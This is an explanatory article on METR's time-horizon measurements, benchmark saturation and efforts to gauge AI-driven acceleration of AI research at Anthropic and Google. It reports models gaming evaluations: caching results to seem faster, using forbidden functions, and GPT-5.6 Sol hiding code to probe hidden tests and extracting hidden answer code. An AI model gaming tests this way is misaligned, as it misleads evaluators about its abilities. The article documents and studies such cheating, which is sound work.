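Small differences between models on RE-Bench mean little. The summary of one METR report places DeepSeek-V3 slightly above GPT-4o and level with Claude 3 Opus, but the results section places it below GPT-4o and Claude 3. Both place it well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Time limits are measured in real time, so the hosting company's speed can affect a model's score, and METR ran DeepSeek-V3 through an outside provider whose speed varied. METR also spent less effort finding a good harness than it did for the autonomy tasks, and expected that agents could score meaningfully higher with more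 time.

Models can also raise their scores without solving the problem. METR had seen some models use forbidden functions and others make a program seem faster by caching, which means saving an answer and reusing it instead of computing it again. The program then measures as much faster, although it is no faster on new data. METR briefly read some of DeepSeek-V3's runs and noticed no cheating.

Best-of-k makes this problem worse because it selects the highest score whether or not the agent earned it. If an agent had a 5% chance of cheating successfully in each run, and cheating always gave the highest score, the best of 16 runs would be a false result 56% of the time. RE-Bench scores also have no fixed upper limit, so one false result can raise the average a lot, whereas on SWE-bench each cheat adds at most one solved task.

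METR now checks for this more thoroughly. Its time-horizon measurements use RE-Bench tasks, tasks from a larger collection called HCAST and some shorter tasks, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR looks for suspicious runs in these measurements using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, although the runs themselves could in theory finish in about a day.

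The eight-hour limit has also become a problem. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon figures take people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the leading models could complete many of them by late 2025. METR has since been building longer tasks and has merged its work on autonomy and on automated AI research into a single programme.

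## Task difficulty measured in human hours

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, and the best score drops to a low percentage. Nobody can say exactly how much harder the new tasks are, so the old and new scores can't be combined into a single record of progress. In 2025 METR tried to solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on the same scale, the time each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

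This scale can cover models of very different ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours, 5,400 times as long. METR's 2024 protocol also used human time, but it sorted tasks into seven broad levels, while the new method uses each task's own length.

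### The tasks and the people who timed them

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources. Most of the tasks that take a person between a minute and 16 hours came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied research problems that take about eight hours. METR also wrote very short ones so that the suite would include tasks the oldest models can do. Some of these take only seconds, such as a question about programming language syntax.

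Lee describes two of the longer tasks in the suite. In one, which takes about eight hours, a programmer has to write code for a graphics chip to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies. In the other, which takes about 30 hours, the programmer has to fix a four-wheeled robot's control program so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

METR pays professionals at least $50 an hour to attempt the tasks. They have an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has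 no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent normally gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from one minute to two. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

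p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b.

Here are invented results for an agent that attempted the same number of tasks at each of six lengths:

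| Human time | Observed success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 76% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 21% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and b = 1, so the 50% horizon is two hours. At the 80% horizon, p = 0.8, so (t/h)^b = 1/4. Since b = 1, t is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work may care more about the 80% horizon.

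METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

METR measures progress by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. If the line rises from two hours to eight in 14 months, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is seven months.

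### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a task takes a person, though many people take it to mean how long a model can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Running all night without finishing anything does not raise a model's horizon.

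METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes under the original method. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

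### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, in under five years AI agents would be able to complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. The exponential trend fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would become infinite by a fixed date.

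In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 and renamed the original Time Horizon 1.0. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or human times of 53 others, for a total of 228. Many of the changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that agents could easily cheat on. METR also moved to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, but this had only a small effect on the estimates.

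The new version left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

The faster trend came from changes at both ends of the period:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval in 1.1 |
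|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

With the new tasks, GPT-4's measured performance fell and GPT-5's rose, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The two trends also used slightly different sets of models.

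### How the scale ran out of tasks

Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But people had been timed on only five of the 31, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Within weeks, METR reported that the expanded suite was nearly saturated.

When this kind of suite saturates, horizons can keep rising rather than bunching together as percentage scores do, but they become very uncertain. METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, because the horizon lies between them. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. In the formula above, its horizon is 64 hours if b is 1 and 32 hours if b is 2, and METR would need longer tasks to tell which is right.

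Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), of METR, gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 estimate was already half that. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but still concluded that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

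Adding or removing a single task could now noticeably change the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that doing so might change an estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even the low end of the interval was far above GPT-5's estimate of three and a half hours, but METR could no longer use the suite to rank the strongest models.

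Longer tasks are expensive to time. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and METR prefers to average several attempts. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part. METR can use estimates instead, but then the lengths of the tasks used to measure the newest models would be guesses.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

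METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not obtain a figure it trusted. The model cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

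METR usually counts a run with cheating as a failure. R&D World gives the results under this rule and two alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, as Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro without internet access suggested. Counting every such run as a failure can therefore understate a model's ability, and counting them all as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

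Leaving the runs out removed the data for several long tasks, and the suite already had too few of those. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR believes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different cheating rate for the same model on the same tasks. The rate also includes only the cheating that METR detects.

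### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR released a new set of tasks, TH2, in November 2026. Some of them would take people far longer than any task in the earlier suites, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at the effect of AI inside one company.

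Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that week-long tasks would come within reach in 2027 if horizons doubled every six or seven months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 40 hours by mid-August, which is close to the new results.

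However, they don't show a further acceleration. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

Models did less well where feedback is slow or success depends on judgement. One task, which resembles part of METR's own work, was to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the designs, with no hidden test to check them against. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This suggests that models had improved but were only borderline useful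 for this task.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The five tasks in that evaluation included a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents have a clear number to improve in the speedrun, but careful people can disagree about the quality of an argument.

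One possible reason for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check the result quickly, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the choice may not prove right or wrong for months. Hard-to-check tasks are also harder to evaluate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish, because each result depends on human graders and there are few results to compare.

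### Objections and METR's replies

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and usually an automatic grader, while in a workplace the goal may change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is finished. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In METR's later study of SWE-bench patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was much shorter when maintainers judged the work. METR therefore accepts that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job.

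Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. How long a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. METR could not explain this. METR's choice of tasks may also make the trend look better than it is, because it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two.

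Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data contradict the horizons people infer from METR's chart. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, where the 80% horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

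The comparison supports METR's warning about tidy tasks, but the exact ratios are weak evidence. Naam converted the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than using horizons that METR measured. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible. If 15% of requests were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could make its 80% horizon very short.

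A second objection is that the times METR records are probably too long for an expert doing their usual job, since a contractor who has never seen a project needs longer than an employee who works on it every day. METR replies that the comparison is fair because the agents also start without this background. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than two hours.

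Some critics think there is too little data to estimate horizons precisely. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and that most were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them, possibly because its developer was cautious about training it in skills that could help attackers. A company that trained on such contests could raise its model's horizon without making it better at ordinary programming. METR has since added tasks and publishes wide confidence intervals with its estimates.

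Those intervals leave out some of the uncertainty in the human times. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

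The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, for instance, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

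*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the standard method's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian found that this was roughly true except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and o1's about 40, so this may explain some of the rapid growth between them. Current horizons are well above 30 minutes.

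## From comparing coding tools to tracking automated AI research

In 2021 Chen and colleagues presented Codex as a programming aid. They suggested that it could help programmers find their way around an unfamiliar project, or draft code for people who could describe what they wanted but not write it. HumanEval measured how well Codex worked. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench in October 2023 for a different reason: they said that language models had improved faster than researchers' ability to test them, and that repairing real software was a harder test.

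A year later, the people building evaluations were also writing about risks. In the MLE-bench paper of October 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that agents that could do machine learning research on their own might produce harmful models faster than people could learn to control them. The next month, METR's RE-Bench team raised the prospect of fully automated AI research. When OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, its builders proposed it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

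### Thresholds for AI research ability

Under those policies, a company names a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra safeguards, tests its models for that ability, and promises to have the safeguards ready when a model reaches that level. All three companies include AI research among these abilities because a model that speeds it up could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. The promise depends on knowing when a model has reached the level, so each company needed a way to measure how well models do AI research.

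Three company policies have each had a lower and a higher threshold for AI research: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | An agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
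| Anthropic, 2025 version | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatic acceleration, meaning two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate in one year |
| Google, April 2026 version | Has sped up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

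Anthropic has since widened its policy. By February 2026 its risk reports covered the automation of research in any field, not only AI.

Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and a test could in principle show that. Others describe how fast a whole company or field is moving, which no benchmark can measure directly.

Crossing a threshold places heavy demands on a company. For its lower threshold, Google recommends the third level of a security scale developed by the research organization RAND. For its higher threshold, it recommends the fourth level, which may involve isolating the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Google accepts that the fourth level could slow innovation considerably, and argues that the whole industry would have to adopt it. The company must also make a written safety case before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold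 or puts it to risky internal use. These demands give a company a commercial reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold.

At first, much of the evidence came from existing benchmarks. In its 2025 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, OpenAI reported results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, MLE-bench and PaperBench under self-improvement. Anthropic used the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified along with its own research problems. Google listed machine learning research as a risk domain in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* and relied on RE-Bench. As with METR's earlier tasks, low scores on these tests were more informative than high ones.

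### After the tests saturated

As scores rose, the benchmarks could no longer rule much out. A LessWrong discussion in *wunan's shortform* concerns an Anthropic system card in which all the AI research tests were close to saturation. The companies turned to internal evidence.

One source of tasks was internal work at OpenAI, which tested whether models could reproduce its employees' pull requests and diagnose 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. These tasks are realistic and unlikely to have leaked, but nobody outside OpenAI can check them for the faults that auditors found in SWE-bench.

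Anthropic also surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal without fully automating it.

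Productivity surveys are also unreliable because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the system card that wunan's post discusses, heavy users of the model estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and an average above three. One participant in the discussion didn't believe these estimates, citing a METR trial in which people had overestimated the benefit. In METR's own 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the change was that large.

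Counts of output are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR distinguishes three meanings of "speed-up": how much faster people do their old tasks, how much faster they do their new ones, and how much more value they produce. If an engineer uses AI to build a chart tool in an hour that would otherwise have taken three days, the speed-up on that task is large, but the gain in value is small if the tool was never worth three days of work.

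The last resort is to measure the pace of progress itself, which Google's framework explicitly allows for AI research. For other dangers, the company has to assume that outsiders might try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so it treats its own progress as fair evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

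METR tried to measure that pace from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

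METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

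The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate based on the index | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first explanation would weaken the case for a twofold acceleration.

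Some or all of the apparent acceleration on the graph could instead be a single jump, because Anthropic introduced a new line of models, Mythos, during this period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's graph rule out this explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and got a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, AI research has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central figure.

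It is harder still to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

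Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." That is a reasonable aim, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR said the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have read it differently. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

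The estimates matter because they fall close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

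In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, no measurement of this kind can show whether a company is above or below two. The comparison periods also differ, since METR measured against March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average for 2018 to 2024.

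### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that the company's AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This is relevant to Google's lower threshold, which depends on whether progress has sped up.

Google and Anthropic could both be right, since one company may use AI more effectively in its research than the other. They may also be measuring different things. "End-to-end" acceleration is a demanding standard because a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. METR's estimate for Anthropic covered only improvement on well-specified tasks.

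Google's account has also shifted. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so the situation may have changed in a few weeks. But an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and the phrase "a major factor" doesn't quantify the rate of progress.

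### Experiments on researchers and experiments by models

A randomized experiment avoids some of these problems, because it compares people whose only systematic difference is the AI they use. METR had already tried this by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that in METR's first trial, with data from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. A second trial began that August, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who refused may well have been the ones AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long they had spent on any one task.

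In METR's next design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked with AI. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

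A benchmark that runs agents alone can't show this, because people and models work together at AI companies. Other groups could also repeat the experiment, unlike the assessment of Anthropic. But it measures the difference between two models, not the benefit of having AI at all, and it uses a single task with a clear number to improve. METR calls the work a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

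Faster coding may not speed up AI research much if experiments use up all the available chips, but a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill with eight open-ended research problems. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent has the same setup in every run, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours by the clock.

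The score, called a multiplier, is a ratio of computing power. If an expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is two. The benchmark used 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may have been only slightly better than the best experts.

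The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while the quality of the final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing power adds five points to a result, for example, a five-point lead over an expert is equivalent to doubling the computing power, and a 20-point lead is equivalent to multiplying it by 16. A modest improvement in results can therefore produce a large increase in the multiplier. Forecasters concerned with scarce chips have reason to prefer the multiplier, but its faster growth does not mean that the quality of research has suddenly leapt.

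TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where models still do poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models roughly matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This standard is a little unfair to them, since a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

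### The case for keeping public benchmarks

Company data can show whether unreleased models are ahead of the public trend and whether a whole organization is working faster, which a benchmark can't. But the company decides what evaluators see and what they may publish. If Anthropic's index had an error like the misread test names in SWE-bench, outsiders would have little chance of finding it. Yu and colleagues found that error because they had access to the tasks, the grading software and the agents' patches.

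The inside evidence also depends on benchmarks. AECI is built from benchmark scores, so saturated or faulty tests would distort it too. The figure of 1.4 is the strongest reason in the public evidence to doubt a twofold acceleration, and it came from the scores of other developers' models, so Anthropic's internal records could not have produced it.

Outsiders can also use public records of discoveries, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did in August 2026 to look for signs that AI had sped up discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can repeat their analysis, but discoveries may become public long after the research that led to them.

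Companies could also publish more without giving away their methods. METR's graph included index scores for several unreleased Anthropic models under labels such as "Model 2". Those few points were enough for dprkay to test the idea of a one-off jump, but dprkay had to guess each model's family from the dates and scores, and the size of the remaining acceleration depends on that guess.
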